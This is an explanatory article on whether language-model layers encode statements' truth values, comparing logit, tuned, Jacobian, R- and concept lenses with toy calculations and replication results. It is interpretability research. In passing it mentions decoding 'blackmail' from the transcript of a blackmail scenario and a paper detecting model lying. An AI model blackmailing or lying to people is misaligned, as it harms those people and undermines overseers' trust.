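# Do language model layers encode whether a statement is true? The evidence from logit-lens decodings

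## What it would mean for a layer to encode a truth value

A language model takes in a passage, processes it through a long series of steps called layers, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Between input and output, the layers produce only lists of numbers. Researchers have several methods for turning the numbers at any layer into a ranked list of words, and the simplest is the logit lens. When a model has just processed a false statement, words such as "false", "wrong" or "fake" sometimes rank high in such a list, and some researchers take this as a sign that the model has judged the statement.

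Whether decoding the word "true" from a layer is a sign that the layer encodes a truth value depends on what "true" means in the prompt and how much one claims with the word "encode". Both are easier to clarify by following what happens inside a model as it reads a sentence such as "Paris is in Italy."

### One pass through the model

The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary: whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "Paris is in Italy." might become five tokens: "Paris", "is", "in", "Italy" and the full stop. The splits vary between models and are not always what a reader would expect. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, usually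 several thousand. At this stage, the vector for "Italy" encodes little more than which word it is.

The layers do the rest. Each has two parts. One part, attention, moves information between positions, so that the vector at "Italy" can take in something from "Paris", "is" and "in". It can never take in anything from later positions. The other part, a small neural network, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it finds; each computes an update and adds it on. The result is a running sum at every token position, the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes as a memory common to all the layers, each of which draws on it and adds to it. A hidden state is this sum as it stands at one position after a given layer. In symbols, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

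$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the update from attention and $m_\ell$ the update from the small network.

After the last layer $L$ the model rescales the hidden state (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Out comes one score per token, its logit:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L).$$

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the model draws its next token from these, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

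$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose there were only three candidates after "Paris is in", with logits of 3 for "France", 1 for "Italy" and 0 for "the". Softmax would turn these into probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A lens applies this last step, with or without a correction, to a hidden state from an earlier layer. According to the explainer *J-Space* (2026), the logit lens shows which token would come out if the remaining layers added nothing.

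The model makes a prediction at every position, not only the last, so it matters which position we examine for a truth value. At "in", the model has not yet processed "Italy". The hidden state there can favour a country, but it cannot encode whether the statement is true, because the statement is incomplete. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore splits each statement into two parts, such as "The city of Riga is in" and "Latvia", and treats only the second as able to carry a signal of truth.

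Language models are trained to produce token scores, and nothing in that procedure explicitly requires them to represent truth. If a layer marks sentences as true or false, it does so because the mark helped the model predict text during training. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider this a real possibility. They argue that inferring from a model's training goal that it cannot track truth confuses the goal with the means of reaching it. Whether a given model tracks truth is therefore an empirical question.

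### Five things a "false" could reflect

"Paris is in Italy" is false because of where Paris is, but a model has only what it learned in training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore define truth relative to the model's internal knowledge. A statement counts as true if its probability given that knowledge reaches some threshold, as false if the probability of its negation does, and as neither if both fall short. "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", which uses two invented names, is neither. Their harder case is "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is geographically false. If Bissau never appeared in the model's training data, the model has no basis for classifying the statement as false, and a researcher who labels it "false" is describing geography rather than the model's knowledge.

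If a prompt begins with a story that places Paris in Italy, the story entails "Paris is in Italy", so that sentence is true given the premise. The premise also contradicts "Paris is in France", since a city lies in one country, but it doesn't affect "Paris has a large museum". In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) distinguish $P(H)$, the probability of a hypothesis on its own, from $P(H \mid Q)$, its probability given a premise $Q$. They also point out that a model could either accept $Q$ because the prompt asserts it or rely on its own estimate of whether $Q$ is true, in which case the story would have little effect on its judgment.

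The label for a fictional statement depends on whether it is judged against the real world or the story. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements about fictional places, such as a town of Quahog in Rhode Island, "neither" because they lack a truth value in the real world. Someone interested in stories would call the same statements true. The philosophical paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a reason to separate truth in a story from truth in the world. Imagining represents things, as believing does, but truth is not its standard of correctness. A hidden state could therefore mark "Paris is in Italy" as true within a story without containing a mistake about Europe.

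Logical validity is a property of arguments, not of single statements. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not they are true. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion, as in "Every city on the Seine is in Italy; Paris is on the Seine; so Paris is in Italy." An argument can be invalid even though all its statements are true, as in "France is in Europe; Paris is in Europe; so Paris is in France." Validity also differs from truth given a premise. If a character in the story argues that Paris is in Italy because every Italian city has a river and Paris has a river, the argument is invalid even though its conclusion is true in the story.

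Plausibility is how well a statement fits what one knows or expects of the world. "Paris is in Italy" is more plausible than "Paris is in a teaspoon", though both are false. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) contrasts what sounds true with what is true. Its example is "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which sounds like a mistake but is correct. A day there, measured from one sunrise to the next, lasts about 176 Earth days, and a year lasts 88.

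Last, the word "false" may be in the hidden state only because the model is about to write it. The model's answer usually matches the truth, but not when the prompt asks for the wrong answer, as in the "opposite day" condition of *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026).

The following prompts pull the five apart. The last column assumes a model that knows the facts and does as the prompt asks.

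| Prompt | True in the world? | True given the premise? | Valid argument? | Plausible? | Answer about to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in Italy. True or false?" | no | no premise | no argument | no | "false" |
| A story sets Paris in Italy. "In the story, Paris is in Italy. True or false?" | no | yes | no argument | no | "true" |
| The same story and question, on opposite day | no | yes | no argument | no | "false" |
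| The same story, with the argument from rivers. "The conclusion follows from the argument. True or false?" | no | yes | no | no | "false" |
| "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury. True or false?" | yes | no premise | no argument | no | "true" |

The plain question in the top row is the least informative because truth in the world, plausibility and the coming answer all match "false", so decoding "false" there doesn't show which of them the layer encodes. The two versions of the story question differ only in the answer, so a reading that flips between them tracks the answer. If the opposite-day instruction comes after the statement, the hidden states at "Italy" are the same in both prompts, because no position receives information from later ones. A verdict decoded at "Italy" therefore cannot come from the instruction.

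### Verdict tokens and answer tokens

A decoded list can contain verdict tokens, which are words for a judgement ("true", "false", "correct", "wrong"). It can also contain answer tokens, such as "Paris" or "France", which give the content of an answer but no judgement.

Suppose a lens ranks "France" near the top of the list at "in". That supports the claim that the layer has retrieved the country Paris belongs to. If "France" ranks high at "Italy", that would suggest the layer still holds a fact that conflicts with the sentence. A reader who knows geography will compare the two and conclude that the sentence is false, but the model may not have made that comparison. A high "false" at the same position is a judgement, but the list does not show what is being judged (all five candidates above remain possible) or whether the fact about France contributed to it.

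The name of a measurement can hide the difference between favouring a true answer and encoding that it is true. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, defines a "truth margin" at each layer as the logit-lens score of the reference answer's token minus the score of the highest-scoring alternative. For "Paris is in", with "France" as the reference, a positive margin means that "France" scores highest. The margin is a good measure of whether a layer favours the right answer, but the researcher supplied the knowledge that the answer is right. The margin can be positive even if no judgement of truth exists anywhere in the model.

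Verdict tokens also need to be chosen and interpreted with care. For a behaviour it labels "Obvious-lies", *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) searches decoded lists for a set of words that includes "false", "incorrect" and "untrue", but also "lying", "fake" and "absurd". The set suits the paper's purpose of catching any trace of lying, but it is mixed evidence about a statement's truth value, because "lying" describes a speaker's conduct, "fake" usually describes an object, and "absurd" is closer to "implausible" than to "false". "Yes" and "no" are verdicts only relative to a question. "No" rejects the statement that Paris is in Italy when the question is "Is Paris in Italy?", but affirms it when the question is "Is it false that Paris is in Italy?" And if the prompt asks "true or false?", the verdict token is also the next output, so a lens that shows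 it in a late layer may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

### Readable, specific, used

Say that "false" does rank higher after false statements than after true ones. One can conclude more or less from this.

The modest conclusion is that the property can be read from the layer. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity readable if it is linearly decodable above chance, meaning that a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state predicts the label better than guessing would. For a lens, the equivalent evidence is that verdict tokens chosen in advance rank differently for true and false statements across many labelled examples. A single striking list of tokens is not enough, because a vocabulary of many thousands will often contain something that looks like a verdict in hindsight. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues,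 2026) puts evidence of readability on the lowest rung of a ladder that runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. In its example, a correlation between the hidden state and a model's refusal of a request supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not the claim that the model represents refusal there, and the same limit applies to falsehood.

A stronger claim is that the reading responds to truth and not to something correlated with it. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this is hard to show because researchers need settled, unambiguous facts for their test sets, and on such facts the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its trained probes, small classifiers fitted to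 hidden states, which may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

Showing that a layer encodes truth requires cases in which truth and a rival property differ. The Mercury sentence separates truth from plausibility. Negation separates it from word association, because "Paris is not in Italy" keeps the words of "Paris is in Italy" but reverses the truth value. A template control keeps the sentence frame and is meant to change only the truth value, as in "Milan is in Italy" and "Paris is in Italy", but it needs many such pairs because Paris and Milan also differ in how often they occur. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also require that a reading generalize to new subject matter and that it not assign a truth value to statements about Staakess, which have none. No finite set of such tests rules out every rival. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the hypotheses that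 the available evidence cannot distinguish, and the strength of a claim that a layer encodes truth specifically depends on which rivals have been excluded.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that later layers draw on it when they process the hidden state. Observation can't settle this, so one has to change the hidden state, for instance by ablation (removing a direction from it), and see whether the output changes. *Lagged Coupling* counts an edit as causal if it shifts the answer score by more than matched comparison edits do. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test that asks the model whether "Paris is in France" is true or false, pushes the hidden state towards falsity along the supposed truth direction, and checks how the probabilities of "True" and "False" change. In a more demanding test they sketch, the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry"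 is pushed towards falsity, and a model asked what to take out into the rain should start recommending the newspaper. Because this prompt doesn't ask whether a statement is true, a change in the advice would show that the model uses the truth value for more than choosing a verdict word.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad require an edit to be local, meaning that it should change the probabilities of "yes" and "no" but not of "elephant", because an edit that breaks the model in general would also change its answers. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that a representation must be able to be wrong. If the hidden state mistakenly marks "Paris is in Italy" as true, the rest of the model should treat it as true, for example by suggesting a domestic train from Rome.

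Even a clean effect doesn't show that a direction is specific to truth. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with models' explanations of their own decisions, argues that a significant effect may not be an effect of the intended variable. A direction that represented plausibility would also change the model's answers about Paris, so evidence that the model uses truth has to come from the same awkward cases as evidence of specificity, including Mercury and opposite day.

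## How a hidden state is turned into words

After a model processes "Paris is in Italy", its hidden state at "Italy" is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. A lens turns these numbers into words by applying the model's last step early, but earlier layers may arrange their information differently from the last one. The logit lens does not correct for this possible difference. The tuned lens uses a correction trained to match the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens uses one calculated from how small changes in a hidden state carry through the later layers.

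### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post about GPT-2 titled *interpreting GPT*. As a formula:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Decoding a hidden state with the logit lens amounts to setting the updates from all later layers to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

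The results on GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, were surprisingly sensible. The very first layers sometimes decoded to nonsense, but later ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and then increasingly good guesses. For example, after the text "GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer decoded to "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor"), and later layers decoded to "oregressive".

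Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the logit lens works. Each layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it, which makes it easy for the model to keep using the same directions throughout. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons don't guarantee that the method will work, because another model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and a logit lens on its middle layers would produce gibberish. So if "false" is missing from a logit-lens list, that is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode whether the statement is true.

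Belrose and colleagues found that the lens fails on some models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in an extended version that keeps the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. At "Italy", for example, the top token would be "Italy", which has no bearing on whether the sentence is true. They attributed part of the problem to drift, in which the statistical pattern of the hidden states changes gradually with depth and a few coordinates have extreme values in some layers but not in others.

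The logit lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, a verdict token could rank high at some layer after every sentence. A high rank for "false" after "Paris is in Italy" is therefore informative only if "false" ranks lower at the same layer after "Paris is in France".

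### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to insert an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector) before the final step. Each layer gets its own:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the directions of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. To find both, the researchers run ordinary text through the model, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's probabilities $q_\ell$ come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities $p$. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

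$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)},$$

which is zero when the two agree on every token $v$ and grows as they part.

Training the tuned lens requires no labels for which statements are true. Belrose and colleagues consider this an advantage over classifiers trained on correct labels, which can learn things the model itself has not. The tuned lens also had much lower bias than the logit lens, predicted the model's output better, and gave interpretable results on GPT-Neo.

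But a lens trained to imitate the final output can rank the answer above the intermediate steps that lead to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, compared the lenses on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to give the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model has to identify the planet as Mars and then recall that Mars is red. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards, while "Mars" appeared only lower down the list in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as skipping ahead. Training rewards it, because anything in an early hidden state that helps to predict the answer also lowers the divergence.

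They also found that in the first third of the layers, the linear part of the tuned lens does practically nothing, and the whole advantage over the logit lens comes from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. A word that ranks high because of $b_\ell$ carries no information about the sentence. In the middle layers, the risk is that the tuned lens predicts the answer before the model has worked it out. After "Paris is in Italy. True or false?", it could show "false" because the hidden state contains clues that predict the answer.

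### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens learns which outputs usually accompany a hidden state. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how the output would change if the hidden state changed slightly. Suppose we nudge one coordinate of the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, let the remaining layers run, and record how much each coordinate of the last layer's hidden state moves, at position $t$ or at a later position $t'$. A table of these rates of change for every pair of coordinates is a Jacobian matrix. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions $t$, over all $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

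$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over later positions matters because a model retrieves much information that it does not use immediately. Neel Nanda's *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which includes a replication, gives the example of "Michael Jordan". At "Jordan" the model retrieves basketball, although "basketball" is an unlikely next word, because the fact may be useful later. Similarly, in ordinary prose "Paris is in Italy" is followed by a full stop and hardly ever by "false". A lens that predicts only the next token is therefore unlikely to show a verdict on the statement, but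 the Jacobian lens can show it if the hidden state makes "false" more likely later in the text. A disposition to say "false" later is not quite a judgement that the statement is false, since a text about quizzes could also create it.

The Jacobian lens was more reliable than either of the other two methods at recovering a known but unstated intermediate concept, across six kinds of prompt. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and large for the other four kinds. On the planet prompt, it produced "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but it gave fragments such as "vah" in layers before 58 per cent of the model's depth.

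Why should an average of local slopes give a good reading of a whole hidden state? Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a partial answer. Let $f$ be the function that takes a hidden state to the average of the final states that follow it. If hidden states follow a normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian of $f$ equals the matrix of the best-fitting linear map:

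$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

A one-dimensional example shows that the average Jacobian, here the average slope, can match the slope of the best-fitting line for one distribution of $h$ but not another. The function $f(h)=h^3$ has slope $3h^2$. If $h$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is always either $1$ or $-1$, the average slope is still 3, but a line with slope 1 passes through both points exactly, so the average Jacobian is three times too steep.

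Yan and colleagues attribute the lens's failure in early layers to errors of this kind and to curvature that no linear map can capture. On Qwen3-8B, both kinds of error shrank towards the last layer.

Nanda explains why the Jacobian lens behaves differently from a regression such as the tuned lens, even though their result makes the two look similar. A regression picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept, including what later layers usually derive from it, so its decoding of "Mars" also includes "red". The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to the hidden state, which is too small to trigger that later processing. The equation also treats $f$ as depending on one hidden state alone, but in a real model the hidden states at other positions matter too and vary together with this one. The Jacobian holds them fixed, whereas a regression attributes part of their influence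 to the hidden state under study.

The lens has gaps that limit what it can show about truth. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers lack content that can be put into words or the lens fails to find it. In the last few layers, the lists turn into predictions of the next token, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts those layers as uninformative too. Some lists from the layers in between make no sense to a human reader. A property can also guide the model's output without its name appearing in the lens, as happened in an experiment that varied only the question before a passage.

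The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put the two together. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how those concepts relate. Similarly, in a list with "Paris", "Italy" and "false", the word "false" might apply to the statement or to some other claim in the passage.

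### Why the top word and the true–false margin can disagree

In a toy model without normalisation, hidden states have two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens. The rows of the unembedding matrix are $(1,0)$ for "true", $(-1,0)$ for "false" and $(0,1)$ for "the". The hidden state at a middle layer is $(0.5, 1.2)$.

A token's score is the inner product of its row with the hidden state, so under the logit lens "true" gets $1\times0.5+0\times1.2=0.5$. Suppose now that the later layers swap the two coordinates, so that what this layer stores in the second comes out in the first. The Jacobian is then

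$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Jh=(1.2,\,0.5).$$

| Token | Row of the unembedding matrix | Logit-lens score | Jacobian-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "true" | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| "false" | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| "the" | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Margin, "true" minus "false" | | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The logit lens ranks "the" first but scores "true" 1 higher than "false", so someone who looked only at the top word would wrongly conclude that the layer encodes no verdict. The Jacobian lens ranks "true" first, with a margin of 2.4 over "false". The rank of "true" depends on the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, while the margin depends only on the scores of "true" and "false". In a real model, "true" could rank 3,000th and "false" 9,000th for every true statement, with the order reversed for every false one. The margin would then classify the statements perfectly, although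 neither word came near the top of the list.

Verdict tokens can also top the list when the hidden state barely favors one over the other. We can add a third coordinate that is large whenever a text is about judging statements and that raises the scores of both verdict tokens equally. The rows are then $(1,0,1)$ for "true", $(-1,0,1)$ for "false" and $(0,1,0)$ for "the". The hidden state $(0.1, 1.2, 5)$ gives scores of 5.1 for "true", 4.9 for "false" and 1.2 for "the". Both verdict tokens easily beat "the", but the margin between them is only 0.2, so the list reflects the topic of the text and gives almost no information about whether the statement is true.

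With normalisation the picture changes little. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write out the Jacobian-lens score for models whose final normalisation only rescales the vector. Each token $w$ has a fixed direction $d_\ell(w)$ at each layer, and its score is the inner product of that direction with the hidden state, divided by a positive number $r$ that is the same for all tokens. The margin is therefore

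$$z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{false}} = \frac{\big\langle d_\ell(\text{true})-d_\ell(\text{false}),\;h_\ell\big\rangle}{r}.$$

This is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, apart from the scaling by $r$. A trained linear probe has the same form, but its weights are learned from labelled statements, while the lens's weights come from the model's own vocabulary and later layers.

### Earlier layers, longer phrases and other languages

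Several groups have tried to repair the Jacobian lens since July. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. When they kept only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects, the lens became better at finding intermediate concepts. The J++-lens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and uses a weighted combination of the eight averages.

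Blank and colleagues present the R-lens, which goes further into the early layers, in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026). They suspected that errors build up as the calculation runs backward from the last layer, so they treat some quantities, such as the divisor in a normalisation step, as constants during that calculation. This doesn't change the model's outputs, but the resulting matrix is no longer the true average derivative.

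In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the ordinary Jacobian lens showed it only in layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers do contain content that can be put into words, which would settle the question Gurnee and colleagues left open. However, their examples are associations with a single name or word. Judging "Paris is in Italy" requires information from several positions, so finding "Italy" in layer 5 doesn't make it likely that "false" appears equally early. The R-lens brought no improvement in the smallest models they tested, and larger models tended to benefit more. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses ready-made for eight models, which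 makes it possible to check verdict tokens.

Multi-token concepts such as "black hole" need a different approach because they have no row in the unembedding matrix. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it. The method then averages the hidden states at the end of these passages and applies a statistical correction to get the word's direction. On the transcript of a blackmail scenario, the Jacobian lens showed only "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". However, the template lens shares some of the tuned lens's faults, including a tendency to skip ahead to the answer.

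Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens generates its own candidate phrases instead of using the fixed list. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first words, and the model completes each into a phrase with the original prompt as context. The method then puts every phrase into a neutral sentence, derives a direction from the resulting hidden states, and scores that direction against the hidden state under study. They tested it on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 fill-in prompts whose middle step is a multi-token concept that the prompt doesn't name. The concept ranked in the top ten in 36.6 per cent of cases starting from the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent starting from the R-lens, compared with 21.7 per cent for the template lens. Most misses happened because the right phrase was never among the candidates.

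In one Concept Lens example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one consistent and one self-contradictory. The lens showed "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one, which is more specific than any single verdict token could be. But the model proposes the candidate phrases by rereading the puzzle, so the hidden state only determines which of them is selected. One pair of puzzles also can't show how often the method would report a contradiction where there is none.

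The decoded words are not always in the language of the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the middle layers showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Exchanging "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" in the hidden state changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long", which shows that the English words influenced the answer. Chinese words can also appear on English prompts. Blank and colleagues found the Chinese for "of colour" after the word "color", and Nanda's team saw Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in Qwen 3.6 27B, mostly on ambiguous sentences such as isolated lines of verse. A single Chinese token can hold a whole phrase, so it can show an idea that English would split across several tokens. A search for "false" in a Qwen model's lists could therefore miss the idea unless it also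 covers 假 ("false") and 错误 ("wrong").

### A failed replication on GPT-2

Not everyone has found the Jacobian lens an improvement on the logit lens. A self-described beginner rebuilt it, with AI help on the code, for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), and confirmed that it becomes the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity. The first test used 60 new prompts and recorded how high each lens ranked the model's final top prediction at each layer. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, where the median ranks were 221 and 220.

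The second test, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, covered tokens one to five places ahead, where averaging over later positions should help. The Jacobian lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gap of eight nats means a factor of about 3,000 in probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats one place ahead to 7.3 nats five places ahead.

The experimenter had fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 sequences, but refitting it on 150 changed almost nothing. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, but the Jacobian lens still performed worse in every comparison.

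The first result contradicts Gurnee and colleagues less than it appears to. They ran the same kind of comparison on Claude and found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this an advantage, because a lens that predicts the output well tends to miss the steps before it. The GPT-2 experiment did not test whether the lens finds unspoken intermediates such as Mars. The second result is harder to reconcile with their findings, although the next few tokens of ordinary text include many commas and function words, which are a poor test of a lens meant to find concepts.

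The choice of model matters more than the amount of fitting data. Nostalgebraist devised the logit lens on GPT-2, and Belrose and colleagues note that it works reasonably well there, so a correction had little to improve. GPT-2 medium is also tiny by current standards. Too little fitting data is probably not the explanation, because ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

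Replications on larger open models came out better. *JLence*, a reimplementation that runs on a single Mac, reproduced five of the six findings its developer tested on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The sixth was about which tasks depend on the decoded content. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the developer tracked the rank of "Paris" among all tokens:

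| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 to 4 in layers 7–13 | 173 to 7,962 in the middle layers; finds it around layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 to 61 in layers 8–10 | 50,000 to 120,000 in the middle layers; finds it around layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 in layers 7–8 | 5,000 to 192,000 in the middle layers; finds it around layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | first place by layer 25 | 4,000 to 150,000 in the middle layers; first place at layer 31 |

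"Paris" is the answer here, so its early appearance alone could just mean that the model was predicting the answer early. "France" is better evidence because it is the unstated intermediate step, and it ranked near the top beside "Paris" in layers 25 to 40 of Gemma-2-9b.

The next-token comparison from the GPT-2 experiment gave mixed results on these models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens did better in those layers. At layer 19, its top token agreed with the model's in 10.7 per cent of cases, against 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. Nanda's team reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. These results, and the R-lens's lack of benefit on the smallest models, suggest that the advantage of a corrected lens depends on model size. No one has yet run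 the full set of unspoken-intermediate tests on GPT-2 to confirm this.

### Common words rank high for the wrong reasons

The GPT-2 experiment also revealed a problem that affects every lens. GPT-2's final step adds a constant to each token's score regardless of the hidden state. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, these constants had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency, so common words tend to start with higher scores. When the experimenter subtracted the constants, the median rank of the right token at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still ranked the right token higher, but most of its apparent success at that layer had come from word frequency.

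In a further test, the experimenter set all but the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each $J_\ell$ to zero, and the Jacobian lens then scored highest at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came first in its lists, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries belonged to two coordinates that have extreme values in GPT-2 regardless of the text. The high score was misleading, because the lens had lost nearly all information about the prompt and scored well because common tokens are often correct.

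Nanda suspects that the length of the unembedding rows has a related effect. A token with a longer row gets larger scores, positive or negative, from the same hidden state, so it reaches the top of a list more often. If frequent English words have longer rows, that could explain some of the English in multilingual lists. Gong and colleagues scale all rows to the same length when they compare phrases with single tokens, which removes this advantage.

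Verdict tokens are exposed to both effects. Suppose "true" starts with a constant of 3 and "false" with a constant of 1, because "true" is the commoner word. "Paris is in Italy" adds 0 to "true" and 1 to "false", and "Paris is in France" does the reverse. After the false statement the scores are 3 for "true" and 2 for "false", so "true" still ranks higher, and a single list would suggest that the model takes Paris to be in Italy. After the true statement they are 4 and 1. The score of "false" minus that of "true" is $-1$ in the first case and $-3$ in the second. The difference between the two cases is 2, and the constants have no part in it:

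$$\big(z_{\text{false}}-z_{\text{true}}\big)_{\text{Italy}}-\big(z_{\text{false}}-z_{\text{true}}\big)_{\text{France}} = (2-3)-(1-4) = 2.$$

Row length multiplies a token's score instead of adding to it, so it does not cancel in this way. A long row for "false" would enlarge every change in that token's score, but it would not affect whether the score rises or falls.

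## When the model is asked "true or false?"

The easiest way to get a verdict token into a decoded list is to ask for one. If a prompt ends with "Is this statement True or False? Answer:", the next token should be "True" or "False", so one of them has to rise to the top of the list somewhere between the first layer and the last. Researchers want to know at which layer each word rises, and whether intermediate layers are ever more accurate than the model's final answer.

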